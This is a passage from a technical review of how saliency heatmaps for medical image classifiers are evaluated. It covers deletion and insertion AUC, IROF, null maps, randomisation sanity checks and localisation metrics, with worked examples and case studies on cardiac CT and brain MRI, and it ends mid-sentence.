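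Heatmaps also seem to offer little protection against wrong predictions. In the largest relevant experiment that Ud Din and colleagues found, with 92 radiologists and 2,760 decisions, neither heatmaps nor heatmaps with numerical attributes made the radiologists less likely to follow incorrect suggestions. The experiment used hand-designed explanations, so it tested how people respond to heatmaps, not any particular saliency method. Two of the six studies in the main review that explicitly measured safety reported a benefit, but neither used an ordinary heatmap. One presented evidence for and against a diagnosis, and the other showed clinicians similar past cases.

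This literature has serious weaknesses. The median study had 10 clinicians, and Ud Din and colleagues rated only eight studies as having a low risk of bias. Some results are favourable, including a three-hospital study that reported better diagnoses with a system that used Grad-CAM. But the larger and more careful experiments generally had less favourable results, as one would expect if small studies and questionnaires overstate the benefit.

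### Would a printed score change anything?

Nobody seems to have tested whether readers draw different conclusions when a faithfulness or localisation score appears beside a heatmap. Ud Din and colleagues describe no such experiment among their 51 studies. The numerical attributes in the experiment with 92 radiologists come closest, but they were part of the explanation and did not measure how trustworthy it was.

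Kares and colleagues calculated seven scores for their heatmaps and checked whether heatmaps with better scores led to better estimates of the classifier's accuracy. Participants saw the heatmaps but not the scores. Guided backpropagation had the best value on four of the seven scores, yet people made the best estimates with Grad-CAM. Within each method, better values on a few scores went along with better estimates. For example, people who saw Grad-CAM or guided backpropagation maps made better estimates when more of the saliency lay inside the box around the object. For several other scores, better values went along with worse estimates.

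These associations rest on only twelve classes of photograph, so they could easily change with a different selection. Even a perfect faithfulness score would not guarantee good estimates, because a person can know which regions a classifier uses without knowing how often it is right. The results are a reason not to substitute such scores for studies with people, but they are not evidence against using the scores to check claims about reliance or location, such as a paper's claim that its model "focuses on" a lesion.

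For now, the reason to print the scores is that readers can use them to check such claims. No one has yet shown that the scores make readers more careful. Researchers could test this fairly easily by giving peer reviewers the same paper with a good score, a bad score or no score beside the heatmaps, and asking which of the four claims they accept.

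## How is faithfulness measured?

Most faithfulness metrics test a whole heatmap by removing parts of the image, from most to least salient, and recording the classifier's output after each removal. If the heatmap ranks the parts correctly, the output should drop early.

### Deletion and insertion

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, introduced deletion and insertion AUC alongside a new saliency method. Deletion works as follows:

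1. Run the classifier on the full image and record the probability of the class it predicts.
2. Set the $N$ most salient pixels to zero, run the classifier again and record the new probability of the same class.
3. Repeat with the next $N$ pixels until none are left.
4. Plot the probabilities against the fraction of pixels removed and calculate the area under the curve.

Insertion starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and restores the original pixels, most salient first. If $p_k$ is the probability after step $k$ of $K$ equal steps, the trapezoid rule gives the area for either procedure:

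$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{p_{k-1}+p_k}{2}$$

A faithful heatmap should have a low deletion AUC, because the classifier needs the salient pixels, and a high insertion AUC, because those pixels are enough to classify the image. The two metrics can disagree, for instance when either of two regions is enough on its own.

In the earlier four-region example, Model 1 relies on the lesion in A and Model 2 on the marker in D. Suppose heatmap H1 ranks the regions A, B, C, D and heatmap H2 ranks them D, C, B, A. With plain background as the fill in both tests, Model 1 gives a positive image these probabilities:

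| Heatmap and test | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1, deletion | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| H1, insertion | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| H2, deletion | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| H2, insertion | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.20 |

In the first row, the probability averages 0.50 over the first step and 0.10 over each of the other three, so the area is (0.50 + 0.10 + 0.10 + 0.10)/4 = 0.20. The scores are reversed for Model 2, where H1 has a deletion AUC of 0.80 and an insertion AUC of 0.20, and H2 has a deletion AUC of 0.20 and an insertion AUC of 0.80. Accuracy is 100% in every case.

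The scores swap because H2 ranks the regions in the reverse order of H1. Restoring regions in H1's order therefore produces the same images as removing them in H2's order, but in reverse. More generally, insertion is the same as deleting the least salient regions first, provided both tests use the same fill. Petsiuk and colleagues used different fills, so their two scores don't have this exact relationship.

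"RISE: Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation of Black-box Models" compared four saliency methods, including its own, RISE, on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. With a ResNet50 network, RISE had a deletion AUC of 0.108 and an insertion AUC of 0.727, compared with 0.123 and 0.677 for Grad-CAM. These metrics may favour RISE because it makes its heatmaps in a similar way, by hiding random parts of the image thousands of times and recording the class probability.

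Scores from different networks are harder to compare. In Petsiuk and colleagues' results, insertion scores were better for ResNet50 than for VGG16, a weaker classifier, but all four methods had lower, and therefore better, deletion scores on VGG16. Their statement that the values were better for ResNet50 is therefore true only of insertion. One possible reason for the lower deletion scores is that a less confident network's deletion curve starts lower, which reduces the area under it whatever the heatmap shows.

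### Squares, superpixels and random subsets

Deletion builds on an earlier metric. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, removed squares of 9 × 9 pixels, most salient first, and averaged how far the classifier's score had fallen. They called the result the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC. If $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ removals and $f$ is the score, then for one image

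$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\left[f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)})\right]$$

and the reported value is the mean over all images. Higher is better. For Model 1, H1 scores (0 + 4 × 0.80)/5 = 0.64 and H2 scores 0.80/5 = 0.16. Samek and colleagues stopped after 100 squares, about 16% of the image, because the order of the unimportant regions did not interest them. They filled each square with random colours and repeated the process ten times to average out the luck of the draw.

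Rieger and Hansen (2020), in *IROF*, removed superpixels, which are patches of adjoining pixels with similar colours. Neighbouring pixels carry much the same information, so losing one should hardly affect the classifier, even if the feature it belongs to is important. Their metric, iterative removal of features, ranks about 300 superpixels by average saliency and replaces them one by one with the mean colour of the dataset. It also divides each curve by its starting value, so that a network's initial confidence matters less:

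$$\mathrm{IROF} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(1 - \mathrm{AUC}_n\right)$$

Here $\mathrm{AUC}_n$ is the area under the rescaled curve for image $n$. With the four regions as superpixels, H1 scores 1 − 0.20/0.90 = 0.78 on Model 1 and H2 scores 0.11. Switching from pixels to superpixels can change which method scores higher. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) points out that a method that finds a few decisive pixels may score very well on deletion but less well on IROF.

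The metrics so far use only the order of the regions. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, proposed one that also uses the size of each saliency. It picks random sets $S$ of a fixed number of features, sets each to a baseline value, and correlates the total saliency of the set with the resulting drop in output:

$$\mu = \underset{S}{\mathrm{corr}}\left(\sum_{i \in S} g_i,\; f(x) - f(x_{S \to \text{baseline}})\right)$$

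where $g_i$ is the saliency of feature $i$. A value of 1 means that the drops are exactly in line with the saliencies. Suppose H1 gives A, B, C and D saliencies of 4, 3, 2 and 1. Removing one region at a time from Model 1's image reduces the probability by 0.80, 0, 0 and 0, and the correlation is 0.77. A heatmap with saliencies of 10, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 has the same ranking, and so the same deletion AUC, but its correlation is above 0.99 because it also shows that A matters far more than the rest. An image has far too many possible subsets to try them all, and Bhatt and colleagues warn that a sample may give an inaccurate estimate.

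A saliency method can also be trained to score well on a metric. *DeepFaith* (2025) presents a method that optimises this kind of correlation directly. On one task, the method scored 0.961, while the seven established methods it was compared with scored between 0.14 and 0.19. Such a result needs support from a metric the method was not trained on.

### The settings behind a score

A phrase like "deletion AUC 0.12" leaves a lot unspecified. The inventors of these metrics used the following settings:

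| Setting | Deletion and insertion | AOPC | IROF | Faithfulness correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit removed | Pixels | Squares of 9 × 9 pixels | About 300 superpixels | Random sets of features |
| Fill | Zero for deletion, blurred image for insertion | Random colours | Mean colour of the dataset | A baseline chosen by the user |
| Amount removed | Everything | First 100 squares | Everything | A fixed number of features each time |
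| Better score | Lower for deletion, higher for insertion | Higher | Higher | Higher |

**Fill value.** Sarpong and Commey list zeros, the population mean, samples from the training data and a blurred image as common replacements for removed pixels. Petsiuk and colleagues started insertion from a blurred image because restoring pixels on a plain canvas creates sharp edges, and a classifier might label an oval patch as a balloon. For deletion they used a constant, since a good classifier can often infer what a small blurred patch contained. The fill value can have a large effect on the result. Rieger and Hansen compared removing the pixels that Grad-CAM ranked highest with removing random ones, using 50 photographs and a ResNet101. Grad-CAM was clearly better than random when they filled the gaps with the mean value (p = 0.002), but slightly worse, though not significantly so, when they used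 black (p = 0.09).

**Step size.** Larger steps save computing time but ignore the ranking of regions within each step. If we remove the four regions two at a time, H1's deletion AUC on Model 1 rises from 0.20 to 0.30, although neither the heatmap nor the model has changed. A heatmap that ranked B ahead of A would also score 0.30, so the score would no longer distinguish the two heatmaps.

**Region size.** Grad-CAM scores only a coarse grid of cells, so removing single pixels tests detail that the method never computed. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that finer heatmap grids improved the deletion score from 0.097 to 0.090 but worsened the insertion score from 0.402 to 0.340, because sharp maps do better on deletion and spread-out maps do better on insertion.

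**Probability or logit.** If removing a region lowers the logit from 7 to 4, the sigmoid probability falls by only 0.017, from 0.999 to 0.982. The same drop from 2 to −1 lowers the probability by 0.61. When a classifier is very confident, its probability may therefore hardly change until several important regions have been removed, and the next region removed then seems responsible for the whole drop. Measuring the logit avoids this problem, but in a softmax classifier a drop in one logit may leave the probabilities unchanged, because the other logits can fall by the same amount.

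A paper can report these details briefly. For example, in *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification*, Kibria and Lafond (2026) tested heatmaps for a bird classifier that divides each image into 14 × 14 patches. They masked patches in steps of 5%, filled them with the median pixel value of the training set, and tracked the probability of the target class. They did this once starting with the most salient patches and once starting with the least salient.

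No setting is right for every purpose. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that many metrics differ in which altered inputs they compare, which responses count in the heatmap's favour, and how they combine the results. They argue that the word "faithful" doesn't determine these choices, so whoever runs the test has to justify them by how people will use the explanation. If a paper claims that a classifier needs the lesion, for example, deletion tests that claim more directly than insertion does.

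### What would a meaningless heatmap score?

A score means little without a comparison, even when every setting is stated. In the four-region example, a random order is equally likely to remove A first, second, third or last. On Model 1, these orders have deletion AUCs of 0.20, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.80, which average 0.50. A quarter of random orders therefore get a perfect score on any one image, so only an average over many images can show that a method does better than chance.

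On real images, nobody can calculate the chance level in advance, so it has to be measured with a null map, a heatmap made without the model. Rieger and Hansen did this for five networks trained on ImageNet. Removing superpixels at random gave an IROF score of 50.1 out of 100 on Xception but 68.4 on VGG19. A score of 68 would therefore be no better than chance on VGG19 but far above it on Xception.

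They also used a tougher null map, the output of an edge detector called a Sobel filter. They then trained a network to recognise seven skin diseases, with these results:

| Heatmap | IROF score (higher is better) |
|---|---|
| Random order | 19.2 |
| LIME | 23.2 |
| Input gradients | 25.7 |
| Integrated Gradients | 29.2 |
| Sobel edge detector | 30.3 |
| Guided backpropagation | 33.0 |
| Grad-CAM | 35.2 |
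| SmoothGrad | 35.3 |

All six saliency methods beat the random order, but three of them did worse than an edge filter that doesn't use the classifier at all, probably because the strongest edges in a close-up of skin often belong to the lesion. Rieger and Hansen retrained only the last layer of the network, on a small dataset, and call for more experiments. Still, a paper that compared Integrated Gradients only with a random order would have reported a clear success.

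Samek and colleagues tested gradient heatmaps from one classifier on two collections of photographs of places. The heatmaps beat a random order, at least over the first removals, on images from the collection the classifier was trained on, but did worse than random on images from the other collection. Samek and colleagues suggest that gradients become unreliable on images unlike those in the training data. A good score at one hospital may therefore not hold at another.

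A fair null map should also highlight regions of similar size and shape to those in the heatmap. Grad-CAM highlights a few smooth patches, so deletion removes large pieces of the image. Deleting randomly chosen pixels leaves small, scattered gaps, which can affect a classifier quite differently. If Grad-CAM scores better than random deletion, the cause could be the shape of the gaps rather than their position.

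### Grad-CAM against noise on infant hearts

Karimov, Zaim Gökbay and Baş (2026), in *Confounder-Matched Deep Learning on Cardiac CT*, built their null maps with this in mind. They studied tetralogy of Fallot, a congenital heart defect with four components: a hole between the ventricles, an aorta that sits over the hole, a narrowed outflow from the right ventricle, and a thickened right ventricular wall. They compared CT scans of 42 patients with those of 42 children of the same sex and similar age whose hearts turned out to be normal. Most were infants. They cut four fixed boxes from each scan, one meant for each component, and trained a ResNet18 network on each box. Averaging the four networks' probabilities gave an AUROC of 0.829.

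The last layer of this network has a 4 × 4 grid, so each Grad-CAM map is 16 numbers stretched over 112 × 112 pixels. Karimov and colleagues compared these maps with two null maps. One was random noise on the same 4 × 4 grid, stretched the same way and drawn ten times. The other was a blob in the centre of the image, as wide as the typical Grad-CAM map. They included the blob because they had already cropped the scans around the heart, so almost any map that favours the centre would look sensible.

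The deletion test replaced squares of 8 × 8 pixels with the image's mean intensity, and the insertion test restored the original squares to a blurred copy. The classifier normally averages its outputs from eight positions in the scan to get each patient's probability, so the researchers altered all eight to the same extent and averaged the outputs in the same way. For each patient, they then calculated the difference in AUC between Grad-CAM and each null map. Four boxes and two tests gave eight comparisons per null map, so they corrected for multiple comparisons.

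Grad-CAM scored better than the blob in all eight comparisons, significantly so in seven. Its deletion AUC was lower by 0.033 to 0.077 and its insertion AUC higher by 0.053 to 0.084. Against the noise, it was significantly better in two comparisons, significantly worse in two, and indistinguishable in four. For ventricular septal defects, its deletion AUC was better by 0.029 but its insertion AUC was worse by 0.036. Karimov and colleagues concluded that the ranking was "not reliably more faithful than chance" at this resolution, and made no claim about where the heatmaps localised the disease.

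The noise evidently did better than the blob in most of these comparisons, so the choice of null map decided the result. If the blob had been the only null map, the paper could have reported that its heatmaps passed nearly every test. With only 84 children, small advantages for Grad-CAM might have gone undetected in the four inconclusive comparisons, but sampling error is an unlikely explanation for the two significant losses. Karimov and colleagues think the coarse grid is probably the cause, since one cell spans a quarter of the box in each direction and is larger than the hole in an infant's heart.

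Although the heatmaps failed, the classifiers may still have used the anatomy. In a separate occlusion test, the researchers covered parts of the scan with a cube filled with the scan's mean intensity. Covering the places where doctors had marked the hole, the aorta and the right ventricular wall had 1.8 to 4.1 times the effect of covering tissue equally far from the centre. For the outflow tract the ratio was 1.2, which was not significant. The test used a network trained on the whole heart, with an AUROC of 0.793, so the results do not carry over directly to the four smaller networks.

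### Scrambling the weights

A heatmap that explains a trained classifier should depend on what the classifier has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by replacing the learned weights with random numbers, starting with the layer nearest the output and working down until all the learned weights were replaced. After each layer, they made a new heatmap of the same image and compared it with the original, using rank correlation and two measures of visual similarity. In another version, they randomised each layer separately and left the others intact. If the heatmap barely changes, the saliency method depends little on the learned weights.

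Input gradients and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed substantially when Adebayo and colleagues scrambled the model's layers. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map, failed because their maps stayed almost the same however many layers were scrambled. These maps also looked the most like the output of an edge detector.

The Integrated Gradients map of a bird still showed the bird after several blocks of layers had been randomised, but the signs of the saliencies, which separate evidence for the class from evidence against it, became unrelated to the original almost at once. The method multiplies gradients by the image, so the bird's outline survives even when the gradients are meaningless. Many published heatmaps show only absolute values, which would hide the change in signs. The choice of similarity measure also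 affects how much change is detected. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), which ran the test on a newer type of network, found more similarity between the maps with ordinary correlation than with rank correlation.

In a companion test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. This network can only guess on new images, so its heatmaps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels. The gradient and Grad-CAM heatmaps again changed, while guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit.

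Passing a randomisation test shows that a heatmap depends on the weights, but not that it ranks the regions correctly. A program that used the weights only to seed a random number generator would produce a completely different map after every change and pass, though its maps would be noise. When Karimov and colleagues randomised the final block of layers in the heart study, the correlation between the old and new Grad-CAM maps was −0.024, about what two random maps would have. Shuffling the labels reduced it to 0.208. Grad-CAM therefore passed both tests on the same networks where it could not reliably outperform noise.

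Failing the test is not always conclusive either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the result depends on the images and the task. In a typical photograph, one object fills the frame, so trained and untrained networks may both produce a map of that object. The paper used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the right object for the trained network and gave a visibly different map for a random network, so it passed the test.

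## How is localisation measured, and how does it differ from faithfulness?

Localisation metrics compare heatmaps with a radiologist's outline, so they can be used to check a paper's claim that its heatmaps "highlight the lesion". Calculating them does not involve running the classifier, so they cannot show whether the highlighted region affected its output.

### From one pixel to the whole map

The simplest metric is the pointing game, from *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2016). An image counts as a hit if the most salient pixel lies inside the reference region and as a miss if it does not:

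$$\text{hit rate} = \frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits} + \text{misses}}$$

Zhang and colleagues calculated the hit rate for each class and averaged over the classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. They also widened every reference region by 15 pixels on each side, to be fair to methods with very coarse maps. In their images, which were 224 pixels along the shorter side, this margin turns a lesion 20 pixels across into a target 50 pixels across, with more than six times the area. A hit rate for small lesions therefore means little unless the paper states the margin.

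Two other common metrics, intersection over union (IoU) and Dice, use the highlighted area instead of a single pixel. Someone first has to choose a threshold and keep only the pixels above it. If $M$ is the resulting mask and $R$ the reference region, then

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|M \cap R|}{|M \cup R|}, \qquad \mathrm{Dice} = \frac{2\,|M \cap R|}{|M| + |R|}$$

IoU and Dice both run from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (a perfect match). Dice equals $2\,\mathrm{IoU}/(1+\mathrm{IoU})$, so for a single image the two always rank heatmaps in the same order. Dice gives higher numbers for partial overlap. For example, an IoU of 0.50 is a Dice score of 0.67.

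Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, object that IoU favours heatmaps that cover the whole object, when a classifier may need only part of it. They proposed two metrics that need no threshold. Relevance mass accuracy is the share of the total saliency that lies inside the reference region. For relevance rank accuracy, one counts the $K$ pixels in the reference region, takes the $K$ most salient pixels of the heatmap, and finds the share of them that lie inside. With $s_i$ for the saliency of pixel $i$ and $T_K$ for the top $K$ pixels,

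$$\text{mass accuracy} = \frac{\sum_{i \in R} s_i}{\sum_{i} s_i}, \qquad \text{rank accuracy} = \frac{|T_K \cap R|}{K}$$

A few extremely bright pixels outside the region can greatly reduce mass accuracy but hardly affect rank accuracy. Arras and colleagues use both metrics in a form that requires non-negative saliencies, so methods that produce signed values for three colour channels need a rule for combining them, such as summing the squares. They tried ten such rules and reported the best one for each method, which is more tuning than most researchers could do.

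In the four-region example, A contains the lesion and is the reference region, and D contains the hospital marker. H1 assigns saliency values of 0.60, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.05 to A, B, C and D, and H2 assigns the same values in reverse order. The last column gives the average score if we shuffle the four values at random.

| Metric | H1 | H2 | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
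| Mass accuracy | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Rank accuracy | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| IoU, threshold at 50% of the maximum | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| IoU, threshold at 20% of the maximum | 0.33 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Dice, threshold at 20% of the maximum | 0.50 | 0 | 0.38 |

The table needs no column for the model because H1 has a mass accuracy of 0.60 whether it explains Model 1, which relies on the lesion, or Model 2, which relies on the marker.

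### Thresholds, lesion size and chance

Lowering the threshold from 50% to 20% of the maximum cuts H1's IoU from 1 to 0.33, because B and C join the mask, even though the heatmap is unchanged. *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2020) documents the same problem in research on locating objects with classifiers trained only on image labels. Several papers had used fixed thresholds of 15% or 20% of the maximum, but the best threshold varied widely between datasets and networks. A method with flatter maps could therefore seem better than an older one only because the fixed threshold suited it. When the researchers compared six methods using the same data and a score that did not depend on a preset threshold, none of the newer methods clearly beat the oldest, class activation mapping.

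Otsu's method chooses a threshold for each heatmap that splits the pixels into two groups, with the values within each group as similar as possible. For H1 it separates 0.60 from the other three values, which gives an IoU of 1. The method will also split a map of pure noise into two groups, so a tidy mask doesn't show that the heatmap is good. Another option is to try every threshold. At each one, precision is the share of the mask that lies inside the reference region, and recall is the share of the region that the mask covers. The area under the precision-recall curve, called pixel average precision, summarises the heatmap across all thresholds.

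Some papers apply a further cut-off and count an image as a success if its IoU reaches 0.5. *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2024) points out that IoUs of 49.9% and 1% then both score zero. Researchers had reported a success rate of 98.45% on a standard collection of bird photographs, which makes the task look solved, but the IoU was only 73.12%.

Lesion size affects all of these scores. The Grad-CAM maps described earlier have cells of 32 × 32 pixels. If a lesion of 16 × 16 pixels lies within one cell, and all the saliency is spread evenly over that cell, the mass accuracy is 0.25. Interpolation would usually lower it further by spreading saliency into neighbouring cells. Finer maps also score higher on large targets than on small ones. In tests by Arras and colleagues, input gradients had a mean mass accuracy of 0.49 over all target objects,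 and 0.82 over those larger than 1,000 pixels (about 6% of the image). The larger objects were also less often hidden behind others, so some of the gain may come from easier images.

Chance explains part of any effect that region size has on scores. If the reference region covers a share $r$ of the image, random noise has an expected score of $r$ on the pointing game (without a margin), mass accuracy and rank accuracy. A mass accuracy of 0.10 is five times the chance score for a nodule that covers 2% of the X-ray, but half the chance score for an enlarged heart that covers 20%. For IoU, the chance score also depends on the size and shape of the mask, so a heatmap can score higher than random pixels just by being large. For example, scattered random pixels covering a quarter of a large image would have an IoU of about 0.14 with region A, while a mask of the entire image would have an IoU of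 0.25.

Noise is often too weak a baseline, because people tend to centre what they photograph or scan. Zhang and colleagues scored a null map that always points at the middle of the image. On one collection of everyday photographs, it hit the object 69.5% of the time, slightly more often than one of the saliency methods they tested (68.1%). The best result from their own method was 85.1%. On a harder subset, where the object filled less than a quarter of the image and something else was also in view, the centre scored 42.6% and their method 72.3%. The harder subset is much stronger evidence for the method because the gap is wider, even though both scores are lower.

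### When location and reliance disagree

Deletion AUC is 0.20 for a heatmap that ranks the decisive region first and 0.80 for one that ranks it last. Combining these scores with mass accuracy puts the two heatmaps and two models into four different cells:

| | Overlaps the lesion (mass accuracy 0.60) | Misses the lesion (mass accuracy 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful (deletion AUC 0.20) | H1 on Model 1 | H2 on Model 2 |
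| Unfaithful (deletion AUC 0.80) | H1 on Model 2 | H2 on Model 1 |

Most researchers hope to show a result like H1 on Model 1. It shows that the output depends on the outlined region, at least under the intervention tested, but not what in that region the model uses.

H1 on Model 2 is the dangerous case because it looks just as good. A paper can truthfully report that the heatmap covers the lesion, but that doesn't show what evidence the model used.

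H2 on Model 2 shows that the model depends on something outside the outline, as the earlier heatmap of the chest drain did, even though H2 looks like a failure. Further checks are needed to tell whether this dependence is a fault, because the evidence outside the outline may be legitimate, such as swelling around a tumour, or the radiologist may have drawn the outline too tightly. In this case the evidence is a hospital marker, so the model needs fixing.

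The H2 heatmap is wrong about Model 1, which does use the lesion, so the right response is to discard the heatmap and keep the model.

H2's mass accuracy of 0.05 is not enough to tell these last two cases apart, although they call for opposite responses. Painting over the lesion would help distinguish them, but more images would not if the heatmaps keep missing in the same way.

Low overlap counts against the heatmap only when the designers of a test know where the evidence must be. Arras and colleagues built such a test from computer-generated scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders on a plain grey surface. A network had to answer questions such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", and it got 98.2% of the simpler ones right. The background carried no information, and a question about an object's colour can only be answered from the object itself. With the same network and questions,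 Integrated Gradients scored 0.71 with one baseline image and 0.27 with a black one, so the black baseline caused the lower score.

In real photographs, the strongest evidence for a class can lie outside the object. *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* gives the example of ducks, which people mostly photograph on water. If a patch of water is a better sign of "duck" than a patch showing the duck's feet, a map that scores the evidence correctly will rank the water above the feet. No threshold can then separate the duck from its background, so even a map that scores the evidence perfectly will lose points on localisation.

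Heatmaps that all seem to highlight the lesion can also differ in faithfulness. In the breast MRI study *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, most class-specific methods highlighted the lesion in malignant cases, yet their average deletion scores ranged from 0.336 for Grad-CAM to 0.447 for a method based on the network's attention weights. A random order scored 0.512. The comparison is rough because the researchers judged location by eye and averaged the deletion scores over all three classes, including images with no lesion.

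### Consistency training on brain tumours

Akter and colleagues measured both properties on the same networks to find out whether a training technique that improves localisation also makes heatmaps more faithful.

The technique, Contrastive Grad-CAM Consistency, rests on the idea that flipping an image should flip its heatmap. During training, the software transforms each image $x_i$ with a random crop or flip $T_i$. It then compares two maps: the Grad-CAM map $g$ of the original, transformed afterwards, and the map of the transformed image. The loss is small if these two resemble each other more than they resemble the maps of the other images in the batch:

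$$L_i = -\log \frac{\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(T_i(g(x_i)),\, g(T_i(x_i)))/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(T_i(g(x_i)),\, g(T_j(x_j)))/\tau\big)}$$

Here sim is cosine similarity, and $\tau$, set to 0.5, controls how sharply the loss separates similar maps from dissimilar ones. Akter and colleagues added this loss, with a weight of 0.25, to the usual classification loss. They did not use tumour outlines in training, so any gain in localisation was a by-product.

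The data were 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients, each showing one of three kinds of brain tumour: meningioma, glioma or pituitary tumour. Radiologists had outlined every tumour. Akter and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with and without the extra loss and tested it by five-fold cross-validation, keeping all slices from one patient in the same fold. Li and Oluwadare (2026), in *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification*, found on the same slices that accuracy averaged over the three classes was 3 to 5 percentage points higher when a patient's slices could appear in both the training and test sets.

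The table gives the means over the five folds, with standard deviations.

| Measure | Ordinary training | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93.63% ± 1.91 | 94.87% ± 1.56 |
| Pointing game | 27.24% ± 3.76 | 36.02% ± 4.00 |
| Mass accuracy | 11.17% ± 1.60 | 18.01% ± 2.70 |
| Insertion AUC (higher is better) | 0.73 ± 0.06 | 0.78 ± 0.07 |
| Deletion AUC (lower is better) | 0.36 ± 0.07 | 0.41 ± 0.07 |
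| IROF (higher is better) | 0.57 ± 0.04 | 0.57 ± 0.07 |

Both localisation scores rose for all three kinds of tumour. Among the faithfulness scores, insertion improved, deletion got worse and IROF did not change. Akter and colleagues conclude that better overlap with a tumour should not count as evidence of a more faithful heatmap. They don't claim that faithfulness fell, and the results would give little support for that claim, because the changes of 0.05 in insertion and deletion are smaller than the standard deviations across folds.

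It is also unclear what the gain in localisation reflects. The extra loss changed the network as well as its heatmaps, so the second network may have relied more on the tumour, or it may have relied on the same things as before while only its Grad-CAM maps shifted towards the tumour. Painting over the tumours and comparing the drop in probability for the two networks could have shown which was the case.

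The results for pituitary tumours show that high accuracy can accompany poor localisation. Ordinary training gave an accuracy of 94.87%, a pointing game score of 7.13% and a mass accuracy of 3.21%. With consistency training, accuracy fell to 94.26%, while the localisation scores rose to 12.67% and 5.11%. With either training method, the peak of the heatmap was outside the tumour about nine times out of ten.

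Akter and colleagues report these scores without a null map and don't say how much of each slice the tumours cover, so we can't tell how the scores compare with chance. For pituitary tumours, a mass accuracy of 3.21% would be somewhat better than chance if the tumours filled 2% of the average slice, but worse if they filled 5%.

The heatmaps may well have missed the tumours because the classifier relied on evidence elsewhere in the image. Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2016), in *Retrieval of Brain Tumors by Adaptive Spatial Pooling and Fisher Vector Representation*, describe building the dataset from representative slices with large lesions. A slice chosen to show a pituitary tumour will pass through the base of the brain, where the pituitary gland sits, so the surrounding anatomy alone can reveal the label. Wallis and Buvat (2022), in *Clever Hans effect found in a widely used brain tumour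 MRI dataset*, reached high accuracy on a dataset of this kind without any information about the tumour, and attributed this to how radiologists had picked the slices. Akter and colleagues cite this result as a known bias in their own data.

Li and Oluwadare tested 44 trained networks on slices that showed either only the tumour or everything except the tumour. Averaged over the classes, accuracy was 0.80 to 0.93 without the tumour and 0.36 to 0.48 with the tumour alone, where guessing would give 0.33. Their four network designs scored 0.92 to 0.95 on complete slices from new patients. These results somewhat overstate how much the networks rely on the surrounding anatomy, because a tumour on an empty background looks unlike anything they saw in training, and the hole left by a removed tumour still shows its position and shape. The networks were also different from those tested by Akter and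 colleagues. The low pituitary scores that Akter and colleagues reported could therefore reflect faithful heatmaps of a network that relies on the surrounding anatomy, poor heatmaps of a network that relies on the tumour, or some of each.

The study has other limits, most of which Akter and colleagues list themselves. It covers one dataset of two-dimensional slices, one network design, one saliency method and one random seed. Some training crops kept as little as 8% of the slice and may have cut out the tumour. The training was meant to make the heatmaps more consistent, but Akter and colleagues didn't measure whether it did and show only a few examples. The grouping by patient depends on identifiers that Li and Oluwadare couldn't check against the original hospital records. The study still shows that localisation can improve greatly without any clear gain in faithfulness, since a single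 example is enough to establish that.

### Features that help without predicting

A faithful heatmap can highlight a region that has no connection with the disease, even when the model is excellent. This happens when the model uses a suppressor variable, a feature that is statistically unrelated to the label but improves predictions by cancelling noise in another feature.

Haufe and colleagues described a minimal case in 2014, which Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) analyse in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*. Let $z$ be +1 for a patient with the disease and −1 for a patient without it, and let $\eta$ be noise. The model receives two features:

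$$x_1 = z + \eta, \qquad x_2 = \eta$$

In an X-ray, $x_1$ might be the brightness of the lesion area, which depends on both the disease and the exposure, and $x_2$ the brightness of an empty corner, which depends only on the exposure. The corner's brightness predicts nothing by itself, but $x_1 - x_2 = z$, so a model that subtracts it from $x_1$ is always right, while a model that uses only $x_1$ makes mistakes.

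For a healthy patient with $\eta = 1.5$, the features are 0.5 and 1.5, and the model's output is −1, which is correct. Setting $x_2$ to zero changes the output to 0.5, so the prediction becomes disease. Any deletion test would therefore show that the corner matters to this model. A heatmap that highlights the corner is faithful, though a radiologist would call it nonsense and it would score poorly on a localisation metric.

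Wilming and colleagues worked this out for a more general version in which the two features share only part of their noise. They measured a feature's importance as the rise in the squared error of the best linear classifier when that feature is removed, which is a simple form of the deletion test. For the suppressor, the result is

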